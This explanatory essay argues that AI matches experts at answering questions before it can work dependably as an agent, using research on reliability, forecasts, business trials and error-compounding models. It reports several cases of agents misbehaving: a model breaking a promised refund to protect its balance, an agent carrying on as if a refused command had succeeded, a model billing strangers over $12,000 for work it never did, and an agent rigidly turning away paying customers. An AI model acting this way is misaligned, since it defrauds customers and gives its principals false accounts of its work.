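# Oracle-like and agentic AI: why dependable autonomous work may arrive after expert-level answers

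## Oracles, agents and the claim about which comes first

People broadly use artificial intelligence either to answer questions or to do jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys evidence up to December 2025, describes leading systems that match or exceed experts on tests ranging from undergraduate law to graduate-level science. It also finds that systems working with little supervision still make basic errors, which limit their use in many settings. The sequencing claim is that AI reaches expert-level answering well before it can work dependably on its own for hours or days, and that this order is no accident.

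An AI is oracle-like when someone uses it to answer questions but does the deciding and acting themselves. For example, a driver who thinks a parking ticket was wrong can ask a chatbot how to appeal, and it will explain the accepted grounds, the deadline and the evidence worth sending. The driver then decides whether to appeal, finds the photographs, fills in the form and waits for a reply. An AI works as an agent when it takes a goal and pursues it through a series of actions, using tools and reacting to results. If the driver asks the AI to get the ticket cancelled, it has to find the right form, attach the right photographs, notice when the council replies, answer a request for more proof, and go on to a tribunal if the first appeal fails.

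Oracles and agents can be built on the same software, usually a language model, which is a program trained to produce text such as answers, code or commands to other programs. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses the most computation, in which it learns patterns from an enormous body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a scaffold, software that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one.

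Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One measure of agents will come up often. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on jobs that take a skilled person four hours. (The model itself may finish, or fail, in ten minutes.)

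A system that succeeds only half the time is not much help to someone with a deadline. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated runs and small changes in conditions, as distinct from whether it can succeed at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage it does when it goes wrong.

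Their measure of consistent outcomes is very different from ordinary accuracy. They run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time, the worst case for planning, scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because users can plan around a predictable failure. The driver, for example, would know to file the appeal personally.

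### Tools, oracles and genies

The distinction between AI that answers and AI that acts began as an argument about safety, before there were systems that made it practical. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. He thought it had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example, in a passage that another reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays them, and the user can pick one, change the settings or ignore them all.

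Karnofsky put the difference as a pair of two-step programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then reports the calculation, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, in a form that a person can follow. The agent instead carries out the action. He argued that a very capable AI in tool mode would be extremely useful and much safer, since it would have no motive to trick anybody. He distinguished it, too, from the "oracle" of earlier discussions, which people tended to imagine as an AI with goals of its own, locked in a box and made to answer questions. (The term oracle-like carries none of that baggage here. It describes how someone uses a system, whatever goes on inside.)

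The second step of the agent's program, however, amounts to a single instruction to execute the chosen action. On this picture, acting is trivial once a machine can work out the best action, and several of Karnofsky's critics shared that assumption. One commenter under the reposted objection reasoned that whoever has the technology for a general tool will also have the technology for a general agent. The two sides disagreed about whether people *should* take that last step, but neither expected it to be technically hard. The sequencing claim is largely a claim that this step is technically hard.

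Karnofsky's one forecast was that the tool should be the default picture of how general AI would work, which *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* singles out as a relatively concrete prediction. It concerns the form advanced AI would take and includes no interval between one form and another. The closest thing to a claim about order was a comment under Karnofsky's original post, in which a systems administrator described going from question-answerer to tool to agent as the natural course of automating any process. The administrator would first write a script to answer the question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The results still surprised the administrator, even after long experience and many errors.

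Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the fuller taxonomy in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives. A tool is software that need not have goals. The AI that takes a parking fine to appeal would be a modest genie. Bostrom was interested in how people might keep control of each type, and he doubted that the safest was as obvious as it looked. He saw no lasting difference in capability, because each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it what to do next, does it and reports back. A scaffold does roughly this with a language model, so Bostrom's equivalence has turned out to describe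 fairly well how engineers build agents, although it leaves out how often the loop goes wrong.

Some people doubted that answering could be separated from acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued that a powerful question-answerer needs goals even to decide how to think, including which information to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed a similar idea at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that an AI that can choose what data to learn from, or how long to work on a problem, should end up better even at pure inference than one that cannot. Gwern also offered a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can act where that helps and otherwise do nothing but talk, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to act and when to stop.

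Gwern's other argument was economic. If a human accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a human can at most double its speed through better software, so owners have a standing incentive to remove the human. The human role shrank similarly in "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, a growing share of wins came from a mistake by the human on one side, sometimes as trivial as a misclick.

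Gwern therefore expected users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". This incentive explains why companies would want agents as soon as agents are good enough, but not when that will be. These writers covered the risks of letting machines act and the pressure to do so anyway, but none of them tried to estimate how long expert answers might be available before AI could act dependably.

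### Three strengths of the claim

The sequencing claim comes in three strengths, and it is easy to defend one of them with evidence for another.

The weak version is that at any date, models know more than they can dependably do, where "know" means only that they give correct answers when asked. This is partly true almost by construction, since winning an appeal against a parking fine takes knowledge of the appeal rules and a good deal else. But many narrow machines act without being able to explain anything. A commenter on *Superintelligence 15* classed self-driving cars and automated trading systems as sovereigns, yet a self-driving car can't explain how to appeal a parking fine. The weak version is therefore best read as a claim about general-purpose models that learned most of what they know from text.

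Rabanser and colleagues provide some support for the claim. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that, over 24 months of releases, reliability improved far less than accuracy did. This evidence is indirect because their accuracy figures measure completing tasks, not answering questions, but it does show that a model can be able to do something without doing it dependably. The weak version of the claim would be in doubt if a general-purpose model did day-long jobs in some field as consistently as a competent professional, yet still answered questions about that field worse than the professional. A model that matched the professional on both would only show that the lag had ended.

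The middle version adds that the lag is long enough to shape the economy. Firms would hire, invest and reorganise around AI that advises people for years before AI that works unattended became a realistic alternative. To test this for an occupation, one would compare the date when models first answered its questions at expert level with the date when employers began letting agents deliver a day's work that nobody checked before using it. Models matched people with doctorates on one hard set of science questions in late 2024, so by that measure the lag has lasted about two years as of December 2026, which is less time than many firms need to replace their payroll software.

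The evidence against the middle version would be unattended work spreading through one occupation after another within a year or two of expert-level answers, too fast for the interval to affect hiring or wages. Slow adoption alone would not confirm it, because the delay has to come from the agents' own failures. Gwern listed regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that might delay agents, and either could hold back an agent that works well.

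The strong version of the claim is that scaling present methods will not close the lag, whether through bigger models, more data, more reinforcement learning on more tasks, more computing time per problem or better scaffolds. If it is right, dependable agents will require something new. The usual candidate is continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience on the job without a new training run. The strong version is wrong if agents reach a professional's reliability on jobs lasting days through scaling alone. They would have to do so on messy work as well as on checkable tasks, whose results someone (often a program) can quickly and easily judge right or wrong.

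The strong version is the easiest of the three to defend after the fact, because any system that finally works will contain something new that a defender can always call the missing method. A fair test requires a list of present methods written beforehand, and even then some cases will be borderline. For example, if a company retrains its model every night on the day's work, that could count as continual learning or just as many training runs.

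The middle and strong versions are also more independent than they look. A lag might last 15 years and still end through scaling, if the necessary computing power takes that long to build, and a lag that needs a new idea might end quickly if somebody has the idea soon.

### Who expects what

The best-known description of a knowledgeable but unreliable agent comes from forecasters who expect such agents to be obsolete soon. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario about an imaginary company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, the first personal-assistant agents appear in mid-2025. They are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and many stories of bungled errands appear online. By early 2026 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-1, which knows more facts than any human, knows practically every programming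 language and solves well-specified coding problems extremely fast. But it is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has never played. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and notes that people can usually split a day's work into smaller pieces.

So the scenario includes nearly all of the weak version of the claim, but the wait it describes is short. In January 2027 OpenBrain trains a successor almost continuously, using reinforcement learning on an ever-growing range of difficult tasks and recordings of paid workers solving long ones. During that year its models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. Kokotajlo's team called this roughly their median guess, and thought the pace could be up to five times slower or faster. Even at the slowest pace, that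 year's progress would take only about five years. The progress comes mostly from more training on longer and more varied tasks, so the scenario directly conflicts with the strong version, though the nightly updates to the model's weights are one of the borderline cases.

The group has kept revising its forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) described adjusting expectations as evidence came in and planned to publish changes every quarter. The group had also produced a newer scenario, AI 2040, by August 2026, when the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026) revisited the original scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland.

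Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, replied to forecasts of this kind within weeks in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of its happening within ten. He expects AI to get slower and more expensive as the work becomes more agent-like. That is the middle version of the claim, and it doesn't depend on the strong one, because his 20-year estimate is based largely on how long computing power will take to become cheap and plentiful enough, not on a missing idea. Patel, introducing Erdil and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu on his podcast, described them as expecting explosive economic growth but no intelligence explosion. Researchers within Epoch also disagree about timing. In Epoch's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and a colleague compared their reasoning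 and found that one of them expected major milestones to take two or three times as long as the other did.

Dwarkesh Patel leans towards a fairly long lag, mainly because models do not learn on the job the way a new employee does. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expressed a similar view when he was Patel's guest in October 2025. Karpathy thought an agent should be something like an employee or an intern, and he expected the missing abilities, including continual learning, to take about a decade. Both positions are closer to the strong version than Erdil's is, because they depend on abilities that current models lack.

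Part of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had only just accepted 2025 as the year of agents when the Karpathy interview came out. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he agreed that a human replacement that learns on the job was not arriving that year, but pointed out that coding agents that are very good at running tools in a loop were already here. The lag was nowhere near over in late 2025 if an agent has to be able to replace an intern. If it only has to pursue a goal with tools, agents had arrived, and the open question was how much work anyone could safely leave to them.

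## What finishing a task requires beyond answering a question

How much work people can leave to an agent depends on what the work involves, and much of it is easy to miss when a person turns a job into a question. Suppose the owner of a small landscaping firm asks a chatbot whether a £600 phone is deductible, meaning that the firm can subtract its cost from its profit before working out the tax. The chatbot gives a good answer within seconds. It says that the share of the cost that matches business use is usually deductible, and that the owner should keep the receipt and a note of how they estimated that share.

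Now suppose the owner gives an agent the whole tax return. On Tuesday morning the agent gets access to the firm's bank account, a folder of photographed receipts and last year's return, along with a message: "Please get the return done, it's due tomorrow at midnight. Do the van like last year." Fourteen card payments have no receipt. Last year the owner drove a personal van and claimed a flat rate per mile, but in the spring the firm bought its own van, and tax rules often treat the two cases differently. Some version of the phone question comes up perhaps two hundred times in this job, and the agent could answer it correctly every time and still not finish the return.

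### Six stages of a two-day job

The rest of the work has six stages, which an agent repeats many times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, covers planning, memory, and how agents carry out and repair actions, in a similar order. The table adds a stage before and after these and shows what the owner does, mostly without noticing, when the AI only answers.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the owner does when only asking a question |
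|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A request, often vague | A definite result to aim for, with limits | Boils the problem down to one expense |
| Planning | The goal, the materials and the deadline | An order of steps | Decides that this expense needs attention now |
| Acting through tools | The next step | A new file, a sent email, a figure on a form | Types the figure into the return |
| Keeping track | Everything done and learned so far | A current record of what is settled and what is open | Remembers which expenses are already in |
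| Noticing and repairing mistakes | A result that doesn't fit | A correction, including to later work built on the mistake | Sees that an answer can't be right for this firm |
| Judging when to stop | The work so far and the goal | A decision to deliver, carry on or ask for help | Decides that the answer is good enough |

The agent first has to interpret "like last year", which could mean the flat rate, whatever method saves the most tax, or just "don't bother me about the van". The easiest fix is to ask on Tuesday morning, before doing two days of work based on a guess. Agents often assume a plausible default instead. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a list of "churned" users, meaning customers who have left. The agent counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, although the company had its own definition.

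Even a clearly defined goal can go wrong if it leaves out something a person would take for granted. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, once ran a simulated vending machine under instructions that made its final bank balance the only measure of success. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, but then kept the money because "every dollar matters". By the same reasoning, an agent told to minimise a firm's tax could deduct the owner's holiday as a business expense.

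A sensible plan for the tax return starts with the steps that depend on other people. Suppliers need time to find fourteen receipts, so the agent should email them on Tuesday morning and do the arithmetic while it waits. If it starts with the arithmetic and discovers on Wednesday evening that receipts are missing, it may miss the deadline even if it makes no errors of tax law. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports the same failure to look ahead even in artificial environments with fixed rules and no surprises. Systems that scored one step at a time left the correct path early and rarely got back to it. When the researchers added lookahead, which compares where whole sequences of steps lead before choosing one, the systems stayed on the path much longer and recovered consistently, wherever they made their first error. This is mild evidence against the strong version of the sequencing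 claim, because the remedy was a better way of using a model rather than a new kind of model.

Acting on an answer takes many steps, though Karnofsky's two-step program treated it as the trivial part. In the tax job, the agent has to log in, download twelve monthly statements, read crumpled receipts and enter figures on a form designed for people. Failures are dangerous when they go unnoticed. In another of the cases that Wang and colleagues collected, a computer refuses a command because the agent lacks permission, and the agent carries on as if the command had worked. Similarly, the download for March might time out, leaving a tax return that covers only eleven months but looks much like a complete one.

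Keeping track depends partly on space, because a model can attend to only so much text at once, its context window, and a two-day job can overflow it. But *The Horizon Gap* warns against treating a long task, a long context window and a long memory as the same thing. A scaffold can carry a long task through a small window by summarising as it goes, while a system with an enormous window may keep nothing once the session ends. A model may also fail to use text that is in its window. Wang and colleagues describe a shopping agent that put a "Renewed" item in the basket although the instruction to buy only new goods was still in its context. Similarly, the owner might tell the tax agent on Tuesday that a £480 payment to a garden centre was a birthday present, and the agent might still deduct it on Wednesday.

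An agent's own notes help only if it consults them. Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written and then forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

An agent preparing a tax return will sooner or later produce a figure that looks wrong. It may count a van twice, for example, once as a purchase and again as mileage, so that profit comes out much lower than last year's although sales went up. The agent then has to suspect the figure, trace it to the duplicate entry, delete that entry and redo every total that depended on it. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with large collections of tools, found that agents often make partial progress, then drift off a workable path and never return to it. Frequently they had already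 found a tool that would have helped but did not pick it. The benchmark also replaced some necessary tools with corrupted ones, so that an agent had to reject a tool that looked usable and find another way to finish. When a firm's owner uses a chatbot, the owner does this kind of checking easily, and would question an answer that valued a phone at £6,000.

Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. A tax return might count as done when it is ready to check or only once the tax office has it, and a return with every box filled can still be wrong. Some agents stop too soon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from a research group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of employees, and one recurring weakness was relying on first attempts.

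Some models do not stop soon enough. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work through a weekend on a variant of the Python programming language, free to organise the work, keep its own notes and start helper agents. Ronacher (2026) reports in *Astra for Coding* that after 35 hours and about four billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it had produced a great deal of code and "absolutely nothing of value". This is one person's experiment with an ambitious goal, so it gives no failure rate, but it shows that a model can keep working for many hours without getting any closer to finishing.

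### Which stages fail most often

Wang and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to sort these failures. They took tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) and made them longer, either by inserting extra steps or by joining separate tasks together. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions needed to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. This seems the right way to count, because a short task doesn't become a long one when an agent spends fifty actions failing at it.

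Researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models from 2025. As tasks grew, success rates at first held steady or slipped a little, then fell sharply. The sharp fall came almost immediately in tasks involving websites and robots, and later in those involving operating systems and databases. An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven categories. Trouble with the environment, misread instructions, bad plans, and early mistakes that contaminated later work accounted for 72.5% of them. Memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions made up the other 27.5%, so better memory alone would have left most of the failures in place.

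These percentages are less precise than they look. Two human experts labelled the same 40 failures and agreed at 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge agreed with one expert at 0.84, so the boundaries between the categories are probably unclear, and the judge may have learned that expert's labelling habits. A single run can also fail in several ways. None of the seven categories covers judging when a job is finished, perhaps because a scoring program usually decides that on a benchmark. In a separate study, two email agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely, which counts here as a planning failure.

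Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling up models is unlikely to be enough and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control. If so, that would support the strong version of the sequencing claim. But their experiment varied task length far more than model strength. It shows where one generation of models broke down, and a later or larger generation might break down elsewhere. *PlanBench-XL* gives another reason not to read too much into the final error. Different model families end a failing run in different ways, so the same loss of direction can look like several distinct problems.

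### Putting a model in charge of a business

Business trials combine all six stages over weeks or months. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk by a co-founder of the AI testing company Andon Labs, contrasts keeping a business going with answering a question about how to run one. The company's main simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. The run ends if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model's score is its average final bank balance across five runs.

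By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200. The best models kept up a steady rate of tool use through the whole year, with no sign of degrading, and they were good at getting low prices. This counts against any suggestion that agents inevitably fall apart on long jobs. They still leave a lot of money behind, however. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the scores, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, four times the leading score. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to get there. (That is a straight line drawn towards an estimate, so nobody should plan a career around it.)

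The same GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model can therefore solve nearly all of a test that most mathematicians would fail and still earn a quarter of what a good vending-machine operator might. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is what the weak version of the sequencing claim predicts.

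Results from real shops have been messier. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, because the economic value of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. The first phase, in 2025, lost money through accumulating mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second went better, but the team had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped (IntuitionLabs, *Andon Labs' Project Vend*, 2026). By June 2026, an Andon co-founder thought the machine ran about as well as humans could run it (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). The co-founder has an obvious interest in that judgment, but if it is right, about a year of better models and scaffolding was enough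 to fix a small, stable business.

The old weaknesses reappeared in a less familiar business. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, with a budget of about $21,000 and human baristas. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating, tasks that resemble questions with known answers. It did worse at the daily routine. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and too much bread on some days and none on others. An Andon employee blamed the context window, because Mona forgot past orders once they dropped out of it. But forgetting doesn't explain why Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. According to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona suggested using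 the high-speed oven when the baristas objected, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. By November the café usually made fewer than ten sales a day, and on many days running Mona cost as much as the café took in or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models also invented the businesses they ran. Each started five real companies, with $1,000 per company, and ran them for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. The fifteen companies made twelve sales, and all of them lost money, $2,742 in total. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the sales, mostly of funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising and lost about $203 per company. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, about $89 per company, but sold nothing.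 *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor who was available in time.

Looser instructions produced worse behaviour in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). In the 72-hour trial, seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another model put itself to sleep for over 40 hours.

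The losses alone are weak evidence about the agents' ability. Many competent people would also fail to make a profit in their first three days, a café can lose money because of its location, and neither trial included human founders for comparison. The specific errors are better evidence because most of them would embarrass a new employee. They also tend to occur at the start of a task, when the agent has to work out what the owner would want, and at the end, when it has to judge whether the result is good. A benchmark normally specifies the goal and checks the result for the agent.

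### When a question takes hours

The phone was arguably an easy question, and harder ones can take much more work to answer. Suppose the owner instead asks whether the firm can deduct a show garden that it built behind the owner's house and sometimes uses to impress clients. A good answer could take hours of reading rules and old cases, building an argument, finding a ruling that defeats it and starting again. That search includes all six stages. Mathematics is a stronger example. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems, and such work involves many false starts. If a long task is one with many steps, answering such questions is a long task.

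The objection is largely right, and it weakens the sequencing claim somewhat. If models can search, test and revise for hours and return a correct answer, a long chain of steps cannot by itself explain why they fail. The label "agent" doesn't settle much either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) grades systems on five dimensions, such as autonomy and coherence over time, instead of classifying them as agents or non-agents. It notes that OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses a model that directs its own process. A system that spends three hours on the show garden easily fits Anthropic's definition, even though the owner still uses it as an oracle.

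The remaining differences between answering a question and finishing a task have less to do with length. One is who sets the goal. The garden question makes the goal clear, which is to determine whether the cost is deductible, whereas an agent told to "get the return done" has to work out what would satisfy the owner. This is a matter of degree, since people ask vague questions too, but someone who gets the wrong answer to a vague question can say so and ask again a minute later.

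Tasks also differ in whether their actions change anything. Reading an old tax case doesn't alter it, so a researcher's dead ends waste only time. An agent's failed attempt may already have reached a supplier's inbox. Bottleneck Labs voided every invoice that its models sent, but only after the bills had gone out to strangers. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in testing, from whether the final answer is correct to whether the system has left its files, records and accounts in the intended state. Conditions also change independently of the agent while it works, as receipts arrive, websites go down and deadlines approach.

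The remaining difference is whether anyone can undo a mistake. The agent can redo a draft tax return any number of times before filing it. Many tax authorities let a firm correct a return after filing, sometimes with a penalty, but the firm cannot undo a missed deadline. Wang and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data. Programming mistakes are relatively easy to undo, because programmers work on copies and can go back to an earlier version, at least until they release the software.

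These differences make the sequencing claim more specific than a prediction that short jobs will come first. Agents should become dependable earliest on tasks where someone can state the goal exactly and mistakes stay inside a draft, even if the work takes days. Tasks with vague goals and irreversible actions should come last, even if they take only ten minutes. The owner of the landscaping firm can already make the job much safer to delegate by asking for a draft and submitting it personally, though somebody then has to read the draft.

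## How small failure rates add up over a long task

The landscaping firm's tax return involves about two hundred expenses. Suppose an agent handles each one correctly 99% of the time, a single mistake ruins the return, and nobody catches mistakes along the way. The chance of a correct return is then 0.99^200, or about 13%.

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and nobody can repair a failed step, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish 37% of 100-step tasks, but only about one 1,000-step task in 23,000. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish 90% of the 100-step tasks and 37% of the 1,000-step ones.

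These two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet the second can handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows this by solving the formula for the number of steps. The success rate falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right, so it reaches 50% after 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. Progress can therefore seem to dwindle on short tests while the length of task that models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

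The same formula is better known from an argument that language models can't work. Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, made the argument in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He supposed that each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that models which write one token after another are "doomed" without a major redesign.

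The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it rests on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, which LeCun himself has called a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it finishes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

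The other assumption, that every error is fatal, doesn't always hold. Deducting a £4 coffee by mistake doesn't ruin a tax return, and a model that writes a wrong line in a proof may notice and correct it. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes in time, an error rate of 1% per step does only as much damage as a rate of 0.1% would without repairs.

Fatal errors must be very rare in the text that models write. If one token in a thousand were fatal, a model would get through 10,000 tokens of reasoning about once in 22,000 attempts, yet models now solve hard mathematics problems with reasoning of that length. LeCun's argument was also about answers, so if dependable action comes later, the numbers in the formula must differ for agents. They may make more errors per step than models answering questions do, or be able to undo fewer of them.

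### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count in real work. Reading a crumpled receipt, for example, could count as one step or five. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He used results from METR, the research non-profit in Berkeley that introduced time horizons for AI.

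Ord borrowed his method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an attempt fails in the next unit of task time, given that it has not failed yet. Ord started by assuming that this rate is constant, so an agent that reaches the last minute of a job is as likely to fail then as it was in the first minute.

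Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*. With a constant hazard, an agent that has got through one hour is in the same position as an agent that has just started. Its chance of getting through two hours is therefore its chance of getting through one hour, squared. More generally, *S*(*a* + *b*) = *S*(*a*) × *S*(*b*), and the only declining curves with that property are exponential ones. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, *S*(*h*) has to equal one half, which gives

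*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. It also explains why an agent with a one-day time horizon can't be expected to do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. The agent has a 50% chance of getting through the first day, so it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

Under this formula, an agent can do only much shorter tasks when high reliability is required. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the longest task it completes with probability *s* is *h* × log₂(1/*s*), which is about *h*/3 for 80% success, *h*/7 for 90% and *h*/69 for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, can do 13-hour tasks at 80%, 6-hour tasks at 90% and 35-minute tasks at 99%.

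Ord compared his exponential curve with METR's 2025 results, from 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard would put its 80% horizon at 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error of METR's estimate of 15. For the six models Ord plotted, his curve fitted about as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. But he compared them informally and said a proper statistical test was still needed.

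The pattern also appears in mathematical puzzles. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 puzzles, each with a single number as its answer. They measured difficulty by the times of the five fastest human solvers. For the median of the 22 systems with the best data, exponential decay accounted for 92% of the variation in success. Grouping the puzzles into bins inflated that figure by smoothing out much of the scatter, and the researchers call the support moderate. The decay isn't peculiar to agents, since it also appears when AI systems answer self-contained questions.

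If the constant-hazard model is right, its arithmetic supports the middle version of the sequencing claim. To complete with 99% reliability the tasks it now completes half the time, an agent needs a horizon 69 times as long, which takes about six doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, Ord estimates a wait of about four years. Faster doubling would shorten the wait in proportion. A firm that needs 99% reliability could therefore wait years between seeing agents succeed at a kind of job half the time and being able to use them unattended. The same arithmetic counts against the strong version, because the lag ends on its own as long as the hazard keeps halving.

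### Better on long tasks, worse on short ones

People's success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then give them about a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, although a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce a similar curve.

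In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data using a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, as in the earlier model. The hazard falls during the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every AI model. That persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all, as he wrote in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He put the typical *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

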